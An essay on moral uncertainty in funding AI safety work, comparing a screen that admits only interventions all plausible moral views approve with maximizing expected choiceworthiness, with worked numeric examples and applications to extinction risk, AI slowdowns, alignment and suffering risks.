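# The value lost by limiting AI safety work to interventions that rival moral views all approve

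## Two rules for acting when moral views disagree

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Funders have to choose among projects, and some of those choices depend on moral questions as much as on technical ones. For example, a choice may depend on whether it matters that people who do not yet exist get to live, or whether preventing a terrible life counts for more than creating a good one. A funder who is unsure of the answers could fund only projects that every plausible moral view approves, or she could fund whatever has the highest average moral value across those views, weighting each view by how likely she finds it.

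The two policies often lead to the same grants. They differ when one view rates a project very highly and another rates it as harmful. The first policy excludes such a project however large the benefit, while the second may select it. How much value the first policy loses, and whether anything justifies that loss, depends on exactly how each policy works.

### Moral uncertainty, credence and choiceworthiness

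Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral view is correct, as distinct from not knowing the facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates it with a government deciding whether to tax carbon emissions. Its members know that the tax would make people alive now worse off and, by slowing climate change, make people in the future better off on balance. They still do not know whether to pass it, because they do not know how to weigh future people's interests against those of people alive now. A grant-maker in AI safety can likewise know exactly what effects a project would have without knowing whether those effects would be good on balance.

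A person's credence in a moral view is the probability, from 0 to 1, that she gives to its being correct. Few people have exact credences in mind, but exact numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that people have exact credences, but they do argue that credences should rarely be near 1, because ethics is hard, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident in nearly every field where psychologists can check. Subjects who claim to be 98% sure of something are wrong about 30% of the time.

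Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral view. Some views yield only a ranking of options. Others also support comparisons of size, such as that the gap between the first and second options is twice the gap between the second and third. Numbers can represent a view of this second kind, but their zero and unit are conventional, as they are for temperatures in degrees Celsius. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by 3, or adding 50 to each, therefore doesn't change the view they represent.

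Because the zero is conventional, we can set doing nothing at 0 on every view, and any other number then shows how much better or worse an option is than doing nothing. The unit is also conventional, so a 4 on one view and a 4 on another need not be equal amounts of anything.

### Three families of moral view

Many of the disagreements that bear on AI safety come from population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, defines the total view as the claim that one state of affairs is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. On this view, a new life worth living adds to the total, whoever lives it, and a life worse than nothing subtracts from it.

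Person-affecting views hold that what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway. As the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, distinguish two versions. Presentism counts only past and present people, while necessitarianism counts only those who will exist whichever option the decision-maker chooses.

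Suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Milder versions allow happiness to outweigh suffering if there is much more of it, while the strictest hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering.

One of Greaves and Ord's test cases shows how sharply such views can disagree. An action would slightly raise the well-being of everyone alive today but carries a small chance of human extinction, which they model as no later generations being born. A presentist favors the action because only people alive today count, and they all gain. On the total view, even a small chance of losing a large and happy future outweighs the benefit. A suffering-focused evaluator's verdict depends on how much misery the later generations would have contained.

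Accepting any population theory also means giving up some intuition that seems compelling. Greaves surveys a series of impossibility theorems, each showing that no theory can meet all of several conditions that seem compelling individually. A funder can therefore reasonably split her credence among theories, and she needs a rule for acting on that split.

### The robustness screen

To apply the robustness screen, a funder first lists the moral views she considers plausible. She then fixes doing nothing as the baseline, meaning that the project gets no money and the world goes on as it otherwise would. Finally she goes through the interventions one by one and drops any that a listed view rates below the baseline. In symbols, with CWᵢ(A) for the choiceworthiness of intervention A on view i, A passes if and only if

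CWᵢ(A) ≥ CWᵢ(nothing) for every view i on the list.

An intervention that passes is robust. An intervention is contested if some plausible view rates it better than doing nothing and another rates it worse.

A project passes the screen if it is no worse than leaving things alone according to every listed view, so indifference is enough. For example, a person-affecting view that gives no weight to people in the distant future does not block a project whose only effect is to benefit them. Risky projects can also pass. Most interventions might backfire, but each view's rating already includes the possible good and bad outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

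Once the funder has listed the moral views she finds plausible, neither her credence in each view nor the size of the harms and benefits affects which projects are permitted. A view she gives 5% credence can rule out a project just as one she gives 60% can, and it can do so over a tiny harm as readily as over a catastrophe. Her choice of which views count as plausible therefore matters a great deal, because each view she adds can shrink the set of permitted projects but never enlarge it.

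In return, the funder never has to compare one view's units of value with another's. She only needs to know whether each view rates each project as better or worse than doing nothing, and she can learn this even from a view that only ranks options. This will appeal to anyone who doubts that moral theories share a common scale.

The funder still has to choose among the projects that the screen permits. Sometimes a principle that MacAskill and colleagues call Dominance is enough. Under this principle, a person should prefer one option to another if it is better on some of the views she takes seriously and equally good on the rest. If the views disagree about which permitted project is better, the funder needs another rule, which could be the kind of averaging across views that the screen was meant to constrain.

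Dominance does not support the screen itself. It counts against an option only when some particular alternative does at least as well on every view and better on one. A contested project can be the best option available according to the view that favors it, and then no alternative dominates it. The screen still excludes that project, so the screen's defenders need some argument beyond the near-platitude that one should not choose a dominated option.

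The caution behind the screen has a seventeenth-century precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenist theologians held that one ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed more latitude. The screen is less strict than the Jansenist rule in one respect. If a view considers a project wrong simply because a better one was available, the project still passes as long as that view rates it no lower than doing nothing.

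People also use "robust" in a looser sense. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls the reduction of s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) "an especially robust altruistic cause" because preventing intense suffering is the top priority on several plausible views and a high enough priority on many others. This is a claim about breadth of support, which a funder can weigh against other merits. If nine of ten views rate a project at 8 and the tenth rates it at −0.1, a funder who likes broad support will probably fund it, but one who applies the screen with all ten views cannot.

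### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The second rule borrows the standard method for decisions under factual uncertainty: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without fully curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. If a perfect cure has a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 90 for drug A. She should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better.

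Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, applies the same procedure to moral views. A person takes the choiceworthiness of an option on each view, weights it by her credence in that view, and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the right rule when credences are well defined and the views' values are comparable. They state it in words, as an average, and the average presupposes that the views already share a scale. It helps to write the conversion out:

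EC(A) = Σᵢ pᵢ × kᵢ × CWᵢ(A)

Here EC(A) is the expected choiceworthiness of option A, the sum runs over all the views, pᵢ is the person's credence in view i, and kᵢ is the exchange rate that converts that view's units into a common unit. The common unit can be that of the favored view, the one in which she has the most credence, so that view's rate is 1. If a rival view has k = 3, one unit on that view counts as much as three on the favored one.

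Only the product of credence and exchange rate matters in the formula, so a view that seems unlikely can decide the matter if enough is at stake according to that view. Greaves and Ord say that one theory then "overpowers" the others. They compare this to locking a bicycle outside the office, which makes sense even though theft is improbable on any given day, because turning a key is a small inconvenience compared with losing the bike.

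### Project C, project R, and doing nothing

Suppose a funder has credence 0.6 in her favored view and 0.4 in a single rival. She can fund only one of two projects, or keep the money. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Favored view (credence 0.6) | Rival view (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Project C (contested) | 10 | −4 |
| Project R (robust) | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The screen rules out C because C is worse than doing nothing on the rival view. That leaves R and doing nothing. R is better on both views, so by Dominance the funder pays for R.

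If she followed only the view she finds most likely, a policy called My Favorite Theory, she would choose C and ignore the rival's −4. MacAskill and colleagues reject that policy, partly because it ignores how much is at stake on each view.

With MEC the answer is less immediate. Writing k for the rival view's exchange rate, the two projects come to

EC(C) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × k × (−4) = 6 − 1.6k

EC(R) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × k × 2 = 1.2 + 0.8k

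while doing nothing stays at 0. The totals for a few values of k are as follows.

| Exchange rate k | Project C | Project R | Choice under MEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.6 | C |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.0 | C |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | tie |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | R |
| 4 | −0.4 | 4.4 | R |

The funder should choose C if k is below 2 and R if it is above 2. If k is above 3.75, C is worse than doing nothing even on the weighted average. So MEC does not favor contested projects as such, and with a high enough exchange rate it leads to the same grant as the screen. The threshold also depends on the funder's credence in the rival view. If she had given that view a credence of only 0.05, MEC would have selected C for any k below about 25, but the screen would still have excluded C as long as the rival view stayed on her list.

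C's win at k = 1 depends on the scale chosen for the rival view's numbers, which is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by ten, to −40 for C and 20 for R, would leave the view unchanged but move the tie to k = 0.2. A funder who treated k = 1 as the neutral setting would then choose R.

Greaves and Ord make the same point with two populations, one of 4 people with an average well-being of 50 and one of 16 people with an average of 25. Someone might split their credence equally between the total view and the average view, which ranks populations by average well-being. The larger population has 200 more units in total and 25 fewer on average, so the naive sum favors it: ½ × 200 − ½ × 25 = 87.5. But the average view's ranking stays the same if the averages are written as 50 million and 25 million, and the sum then favors the smaller population by millions.

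Whether the two rules disagree over C and R thus depends on k. If k is below 2, a funder who follows the screen gives up value by MEC's measure. If k is above 2, she gives up nothing, because she would have chosen R anyway. If no such number exists, as some philosophers hold, the formula cannot rank C against R.

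## Which AI interventions the screen drops

To apply the screen to real AI safety work, a funder needs only the sign of each view's rating. The signs differ among the four kinds of work below, and within each kind they can depend on how people do the work and what would happen without it.

### Preventing extinction

The case for preventing human extinction is strongest on the total view. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, which could include an enormous number of people. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. As the mathematician Haggstrom recalls in *Full speed ahead!*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed in 2013 that cutting this risk by one millionth of one percentage point has at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. Person-affecting views also support preventing extinction,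 because it would kill people who exist now.

Some suffering-focused writers disagree. They call a value system downside-focused if in practice it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends making very good outcomes more likely. The classification depends on expectations about the future as well as values. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight is upside-focused if she thinks the future offers more happiness to create than suffering to prevent, but she would be downside-focused if she were more pessimistic. On one rough estimate, a view is clearly downside-focused if it treats preventing extreme suffering as 100 to 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

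The downside-focused argument concerns how much suffering there could be if humanity survives. As far as anyone knows, suffering now exists on only one planet, but humanity's descendants may settle other star systems and create vastly more minds, some of them digital. Even if 99% of those minds lived very well, the remaining 1% could suffer on an unprecedented scale. Anyone who holds that happiness in one life cannot make up for extreme suffering in another may then conclude that human survival makes the world worse in expectation.

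The argument depends mainly on that last premise, which its defenders support by attacking the total view. The total view implies that a large population of very happy people who never suffer would be worse than a population in which even more people live in unrelieved agony, provided the second population also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering ten times the weight of happiness doesn't avoid it, because ten times as many barely good lives would still outweigh the suffering. Some writers therefore hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh sufficiently intense suffering. That position also has an unwelcome implication, as Greaves's survey of impossibility theorems would lead one to expect. It can require giving up an enormous amount of happiness to spare one person a short period of agony.

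People who think reducing extinction risk is good on balance reply that the future will probably contain far more happiness than suffering. Our descendants will mostly want happy lives and will have the technology to produce them, and almost nobody will set out to create misery. Our descendants might also relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, or occupy space that a crueler civilization would otherwise take. Critics point to factory farming. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, and digital minds may attract even less sympathy than animals. The universe also looks mostly empty, so there is probably little suffering elsewhere to relieve.

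Another reply is that survival keeps options open, since wiser descendants could still decide not to settle space. But descendants that wise and careful would probably avoid the worst futures anyway, so the danger lies mainly in futures where people like them aren't in control.

AI also raises the question of what would replace us. If a pandemic killed everyone, nobody from Earth would settle space. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that killed everyone would probably still settle space to gather resources, and it might create minds that suffer. A suffering-focused evaluator can therefore support preventing an AI takeover while doubting the value of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone. AI safety funders pay for both kinds of prevention, because AI safety work includes keeping AI systems from helping terrorists build biological weapons.

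A small exercise from 2022 shows the same split. Five people wrote a critique of extinction-risk reduction to practise arguing against a position, then estimated how likely it was that such work does good on balance. One answered 85%, another 50%, and a third 55% if classical utilitarianism is true. A fourth gave 95% for preventing extinction from AI and 75% for preventing it from other causes. The fifth gave 30% for a hypothetical button that lowers extinction risk and changes nothing else, but 75% for the work people actually do, mostly because much of it is AI alignment. The group was small and new to the subject, but none of the five thought the actual work was more likely bad than good, even after arguing against it.

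A project can fail the screen on much weaker grounds than that. If a funder includes a strict suffering-focused view among the views that must approve, and that view rates human survival as bad in expectation, she cannot fund work whose main long-term effect is survival. She may not promote extinction either. Suffering-focused writers themselves argue strongly against it because it would betray people with other values, discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and risk catastrophes that leave survivors worse off.

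### Slowing AI development

On the total view, a delay loses little value. It postpones the benefits of advanced AI by a few years in a future that could last millions of years, and if researchers use the time well, it raises the chance of having that future at all. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for this reason. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, and its results are far less favorable to delay.

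His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He puts the average person's remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, and a person who faced it indefinitely could expect to live about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

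(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The limit is this high mainly because the calculation assumes that a successful launch would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it rose only to 60 years, with no gain in quality of life, the same calculation would justify a risk of up to 33%.

Most proposals to slow AI ask for a delay, so a second model is more relevant. In it, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying at about 2.5% a year. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes after t years, are

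E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

where m₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ = 1/1,400 is the rate after a successful launch, p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which that risk declines. The first term counts the years lived while waiting. The second counts the years after launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch itself. If research cuts the risk by 5% of its current level each year, the formula gives these changes in life expectancy, compared with launching today:

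| Risk of launching today | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −23 years | −226 years |
| 20% | −13 years | −151 years |
| 50% | +18 years | +73 years |

On this model, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 32%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is just under nine years, and the launch then goes ahead with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

The total view implies a different verdict on the one-year delay in the first row. Each living person loses 23 years in expectation from the delay, but it also cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.5%. That reduction outweighs the loss if future generations would enjoy more than about 4,700 years of life for each person alive today, as they would if a population of today's size lasted longer than that. Proponents of the total view generally expect far more. Such a delay is therefore contested in the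 same way as project C, with the total view as the favored view and the person-affecting view as the rival.

A funder who expects a 50% risk faces no such conflict, because both views favor the delay. Two funders with the same list of moral views can therefore disagree about whether the screen drops a particular slowdown, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is or how quickly safety research is progressing.

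The length of delay that the person-affecting view favors also depends on the details of the view. Discounting future years favors longer delays in the basic model, but it can favor shorter ones if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now. Giving priority to the worst off usually favors an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But if years beyond about 70 add little to a life, the view favors much longer delays. Bostrom rejects the idea that these later years add little, because he thinks people who say they would not want a very long life are picturing the illnesses of old age.

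He says that the models do not on their own support racing ahead or any other policy, because nobody controls the launch date and attempts to change it have other effects. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out the impersonal perspective, which counts possible future generations. In a note before the text, he writes that he had planned to analyze that perspective too and that the work "might never get done".

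There is a case for one kind of pause even within these limits. Once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people), safety researchers can test the real system and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, somewhat slower progress for about a year, and sharply diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, people alive today do best if developers reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The total view should also approve of this late pause, because it helps existing people and lowers the risk of extinction.

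*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose computing power keeps growing during a pause, which lets it catch up quickly afterward and spend less time at the more dangerous stages. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to accumulated hazard during the wait and cuts it by 0.201 afterward. The benefit shrinks as the pause moves later, and a pause that begins after about month 13 increases the risk. This is compatible with Bostrom's case for a late pause, which relies on what researchers learn from the finished system, but a late pause in which they learn little could be harmful on every moral view.

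Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programs, enforcement might require a dangerously powerful state, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He considers a pause least risky when a leading developer gives up part of its head start, because such a pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up.

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom publishes the half of the analysis that favors speed and leaves the other half for later. He adds that many people care about future generations as well as their own well-being, and he thinks most would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence. His point about preferences matters most for the screen, because if a person's life goes worse when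 her hopes for humanity fail, a moral view that counts only existing people could favor a slowdown at risk levels where Bostrom's model opposes it.

Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote remark that the probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of people who die. Under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain, as long as the other 3% could each expect to live another 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. One reply is that killing a random group of people differs morally from letting a risky technology go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Another is that the simplest model leaves out how benefits are distributed. Both replies imply that life expectancy alone cannot determine a person-affecting view's rating.

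By December 2026 slowing AI had become a mainstream proposal. In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed him but policymakers' reactions were mixed. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that President Trump opposes broad restrictions.

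Amodei set out proposals for legislation on 30 November. They include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, although smaller-scale research continues. In a more drastic proposal, more than two dozen researchers suggest replacing the chips that can train new models with chips that can only run existing ones, for perhaps ten years. Nautilus interviewed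 two of them for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, which reports that the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

These proposals would fare differently under the screen. A six-week delay by one company does little harm to existing people and resembles the kind of pause Bostrom finds least objectionable. On his second model, a ten-year halt would reduce their life expectancy by more than a century each if the risk is 20%. A permanent ban would forgo the benefits altogether.

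### Technical alignment

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Each family of views gives a reason to support it. On the total view, it matters because it protects the long-term future. In Bostrom's simplest model, each percentage point of catastrophe risk that the research removes adds 14 years to the life expectancy of existing people. Alignment can bring this gain without delaying AI, so it is easier to support on a person-affecting view than a slowdown is.

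The suffering-focused reason is less obvious. A superintelligence indifferent to suffering might create sentient programs whenever they were even slightly useful. For example, it might use them as workers inside its own systems, or run detailed simulations of evolution whose inhabitants could feel pain. If it cared about suffering, it would give up some efficiency to prevent this, perhaps by running fewer or less detailed simulations.

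Alignment work might only partly succeed, which raises doubts about it. The resulting AI could have goals that are close to human values but wrong in an important way, and a few such near misses could be worse than ordinary misalignment. Suppose developers tell an AI to create as many happy minds as possible but define happiness wrongly. It might fill space with suffering minds, whereas an AI with an unrelated goal would have no reason to create so many. An AI could also faithfully serve cruel or careless people. And if an AI cared about human welfare, a hostile AI could threaten to create suffering to try to extort concessions from it.

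Most near misses would probably involve no more suffering than ordinary misalignment, but a suffering-focused evaluator gives the rare exceptions great weight. Some suffering-focused writers therefore consider alignment roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers ignore these failures, and strongly positive if they guard against them. One safeguard is corrigibility, which means that a system allows people to correct it or shut it down. Another is not giving early systems a complete specification of human values, since a mistake in it could be disastrous.

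A rating this close to zero is a problem for the screen because new evidence about near misses could push it from slightly positive to slightly negative, and the project would go from permitted to forbidden. Under MEC, such a small change would hardly matter at ordinary exchange rates.

### Preventing futures with vast suffering

Preventing vast suffering is perhaps the strongest candidate for common ground. No view discussed here regards suffering as good in itself. Preventing it is the top priority on suffering-focused views, and the total view subtracts suffering from the total. A strict person-affecting view may be indifferent, since most of the beings at risk do not yet exist, but indifference is enough to pass the screen. Some people with person-affecting views also hold that creating a miserable life is bad even though creating a happy one is neutral, so they have a positive reason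 to support the work.

The argument for making this work a priority again rests on scale. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues indefinitely much as it is now, and a 10% chance that a civilization spreads through space and fills it with suffering. Cutting the chance of the second outcome by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every future of the first kind into a paradise, because that would end suffering on only one planet. For someone mainly concerned with suffering, reducing the risk of the worst futures is therefore a better use of money than trying to create ideal ones.

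The views agree less about methods. If nearly everyone in some future would flourish but a minority would suffer terribly because of a specific problem, almost every view favors solving that problem and leaving the rest of the future intact. Preventing the whole future would also prevent the suffering, but only the most suffering-focused views would approve. Many practical measures fall between these extremes. A ban on sentient software, for instance, would prevent both digital suffering and digital happiness, so someone who holds the total view and expects digital minds to be mostly happy would have to oppose it.

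Work that avoids this conflict changes how a future turns out without making it less likely to happen. Examples include persuading people to take the suffering of non-human minds seriously, improving cooperation between countries, and finding ways to keep AI systems from carrying out threats against one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk claims that reducing these risks is an especially robust cause. This is convincing for work of this kind, but not for every measure that would reduce expected suffering.

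### The signs side by side

The table gives the sign each view assigns to an intervention, relative to doing nothing. "Argued" means a writer on the subject has made the case for that sign, and "inferred" means the sign follows from the view's general commitments. The table assumes each intervention works roughly as intended.

| Intervention | Total view | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused view | Result under the screen |
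|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from an AI-assisted pandemic | + (argued) | + (inferred) | − on strict versions (argued) | Dropped if a strict version is on the list |
| Slowing AI for years before AGI | + (argued) | − if risk is low, + if high (argued) | + (inferred) | Dropped if the funder thinks risk is low |
| Pausing briefly between AGI and full deployment | + (inferred) | + (argued) | + (inferred) | Passes |
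| Alignment research in general | + (argued) | + (inferred) | 0 or slightly + (argued) | Passes narrowly |
| Alignment research that guards against the worst failures | + (argued) | + (inferred) | + (argued) | Passes |
| Preventing vast suffering by targeted means | + (argued) | 0 or + (inferred) | + (argued) | Passes |
| Preventing vast suffering by keeping civilization out of space | − (argued) | 0 (inferred) | + on strict versions (argued) | Dropped if the total view is on the list |

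The signs for suffering-focused views are the least certain, because they depend on forecasts about digital minds and space settlement that nobody can check. Three of the seven interventions can fail the screen when each is judged separately, leaving aside any value in keeping people with different moral views on good terms.

The three interventions the screen drops mostly affect whether humanity has a long future or when advanced AI arrives. The ones that pass mostly affect how well things go if AI arrives and humanity survives. The total view assigns enormous value to humanity having a long future, so excluding two of the three can lose a great deal of value on that view. Alignment and the prevention of vast suffering are also high-stakes work that concerns the distant future, but they pass if people design them carefully.

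Some near-term measures with modest stakes can fail the screen too. Bostrom points out that restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centers, and laws that make it harder to lay off workers would probably slow AI a little, even if people propose them for unrelated reasons. At a low estimate of AI risk, a person-affecting view would count that delay as a harm. If the harm even slightly outweighed the measure's benefits to existing people, the screen would exclude the measure, just as it excludes a ten-year halt.

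## How to measure the value given up

The sign of the value each view assigns to a project determines whether the screen drops it, but the loss from dropping it depends on the size of those values. A funder's forgone value is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the best choice the screen admits. She can measure it by her favored view alone or by expected choiceworthiness, which takes every view into account. The two measures can give very different results for the same project.

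### The loss on the favored view

In the running example, project C is worth 10 units and project R is worth 2 under the favored view. The screen excludes C, so the best remaining choice is R, and the loss is 8 of the 10 units. The percentage lost, 80%, is more useful because it does not depend on the view's arbitrary unit.

This calculation uses only one view's ratings, so it needs no exchange rate between views. The ratings do have to show how much better one intervention is than another. If they only rank the interventions, the funder can tell that the screen moves her from the view's first choice to a lower one, but not how much worse the lower one is.

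She loses the 80% if the favored view is correct, and she gives that a probability of only 0.6. If the rival view is correct, replacing C with R raises the value by 6 units, from −4 to 2. The 80% figure therefore measures the loss from the screen for someone committed to the favored view, and leaves out the harm that the screen is meant to prevent.

It also assumes that she picks the permitted project with the highest value on the favored view. Suppose a second robust project were worth 1 on the favored view and 5 on the rival view. If she chose it because of its value on the rival view, the loss on the favored view would be 9. The screen would account for 8 units of that loss, and her choice among the permitted projects would account for the other 1.

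### The loss in expected choiceworthiness

An average over the views includes the rival's gain. With an exchange rate of k, project C is worth 6 − 1.6k and project R is worth 1.2 + 0.8k. The screen therefore gives up 4.8 − 2.4k if k is below 2, and nothing otherwise.

| Exchange rate k | Best available | Best admitted | Loss | Loss as a share of the best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C, 5.2 | R, 1.6 | 3.6 | 69% |
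| 1 | C, 4.4 | R, 2.0 | 2.4 | 55% |
| 2 | C or R, 2.8 | R, 2.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | R, 4.4 | R, 4.4 | 0 | 0% |

The screen stops costing anything at k = 2. We can find this break-even rate for any such pair of projects. Let p be the funder's credence in the favored view and 1 − p her credence in the rival. Replacing C with R costs the favored view L units and gains the rival view G units. Weighted by credence and converted into the favored view's units, the cost is pL and the gain is (1 − p)kG. These are equal when k has the value

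k* = [p / (1 − p)] × (L / G)

In the example, k* = (0.6 / 0.4) × (8 / 6) = 2. The screen loses pL − (1 − p)kG in value if k is below k*, and nothing if k is above it.

The formula separates the funder's confidence from the stakes. If her credence in the favored view rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the break-even rate rises from 2 to 12. If her credences stay the same but C is worth 100 instead of 10 on the favored view, L becomes 98 and the break-even rate is 24.5. A large upside on the favored view therefore increases the value lost to the screen and makes it harder for the rival's objection to outweigh that upside.

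The quality of the robust project also matters, because G includes R's benefit to the rival as well as the harm C would have done. If the rival were indifferent to R, G would be 4 and the break-even rate would rise to 3. With no robust project, the rate would be 3.75, the point at which C becomes worse than doing nothing.

With several rivals, C is the better choice when pL is greater than the sum of pᵢkᵢGᵢ across them. Gᵢ is negative for any view that rates C above R. Suppose the funder splits her 0.4 equally between two rivals. One rates C at −4 and R at 2, as before, and the other rates C at 6 and R at 2. With both exchange rates at 1, C comes to 6 − 0.8 + 1.2 = 6.4 and R still comes to 2.0, so the loss rises from 2.4 to 4.4. Another view's support for a contested project increases the loss from excluding it, but the screen still excludes the project if any view rejects it.

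A funder can use the formula without an exact value for k. In the example, she only has to judge whether one unit on the rival view matters more or less than two units on the favored view, though she can't do even that if moral theories share no common scale. When she is making a single grant, replacing C with R is always an improvement on the rival view. But if she screens many projects one at a time, she can end up with a set that is worse on every view.

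### Choosing the best of what is left

Funders usually have more than two projects to choose from. A simplified calculation, using assumed rather than measured inputs, shows how the loss depends on the number of rival views and on how unequal the projects are.

Suppose the funder has 100 projects to choose from and wants to fund the one her favored view rates highest. Two rival views each approve a random half of the projects, independently of each other and of the favored view's ratings, so about 25 projects pass the screen. One time in four, the favored view's top choice passes and no value is lost. Otherwise, she funds the highest-rated project that both rivals approve. Across all cases, the project she funds ranks about fourth on average.

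The loss therefore depends on how steeply the ratings fall near the top. If they follow a normal distribution, they fall gently: the expected best of 100 projects is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 25 is 1.97. If doing nothing is rated at the mean, the funder loses about 22% of the value she could have had.

Ratings may be much more unequal than that. In a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, the share of projects rated above a level x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and a lower exponent α means more extreme projects at the top. With α = 3, doubling the level leaves one-eighth as many projects above it, while with α = 1.5 it leaves more than a third. For exponents above 1, the expected best of n projects grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). If the screen keeps a share s of the list, the loss is

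1 − s^(1/α)

With s = ¼, this is 37% at an exponent of 3 and 60% at an exponent of 1.5. The table shows the results for other numbers of rivals.

| Independent rival views | Projects left out of 100 | Loss, normal | Loss, Pareto with α = 3 | Loss, Pareto with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10% | 21% | 37% |
| 2 | 25 | 22% | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 12 or 13 | 34% | 50% | 75% |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from the gap between the best project and the second-best. The second-best project's expected rating is about 86% of the best one's in the normal case, two-thirds at α = 3, and only one-third at α = 1.5. When the gap is large, moving down even one place loses much of the value.

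Each independent rival view halves the list of approved projects, but rival views are rarely independent. Two suffering-focused views that reject the same projects shorten the list no more than one of them would. A funder can therefore add close variants of a view she already includes and lose little value, but she may lose a lot by adding a view with a new kind of objection.

All these percentages use the favored view's measure of value, so they leave out any gains by the rival views' measures. To turn them into losses of expected choiceworthiness, the funder would need to know how strongly the rival views object and have an exchange rate between each rival's measure and the favored view's.

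### Agreement and opposition between views

The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that the rivals' verdicts are independent of the favored view's ratings. The loss depends on how often the rivals approve the projects near the top of the favored view's list. If each rival approves nine in ten of those, s is 0.81, and the loss falls to 7% at an exponent of 3 and 13% at 1.5. If each approves only one in five, s is 0.04, and the loss rises to 66% and 88% respectively.

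Moral views agree on a project when the same feature makes it good on all of them, as with alignment research that guards against the worst failures. Every view will approve most of the projects that the total view rates highest because of such a feature. Someone who holds the total view would have passed over many of the rejected projects anyway.

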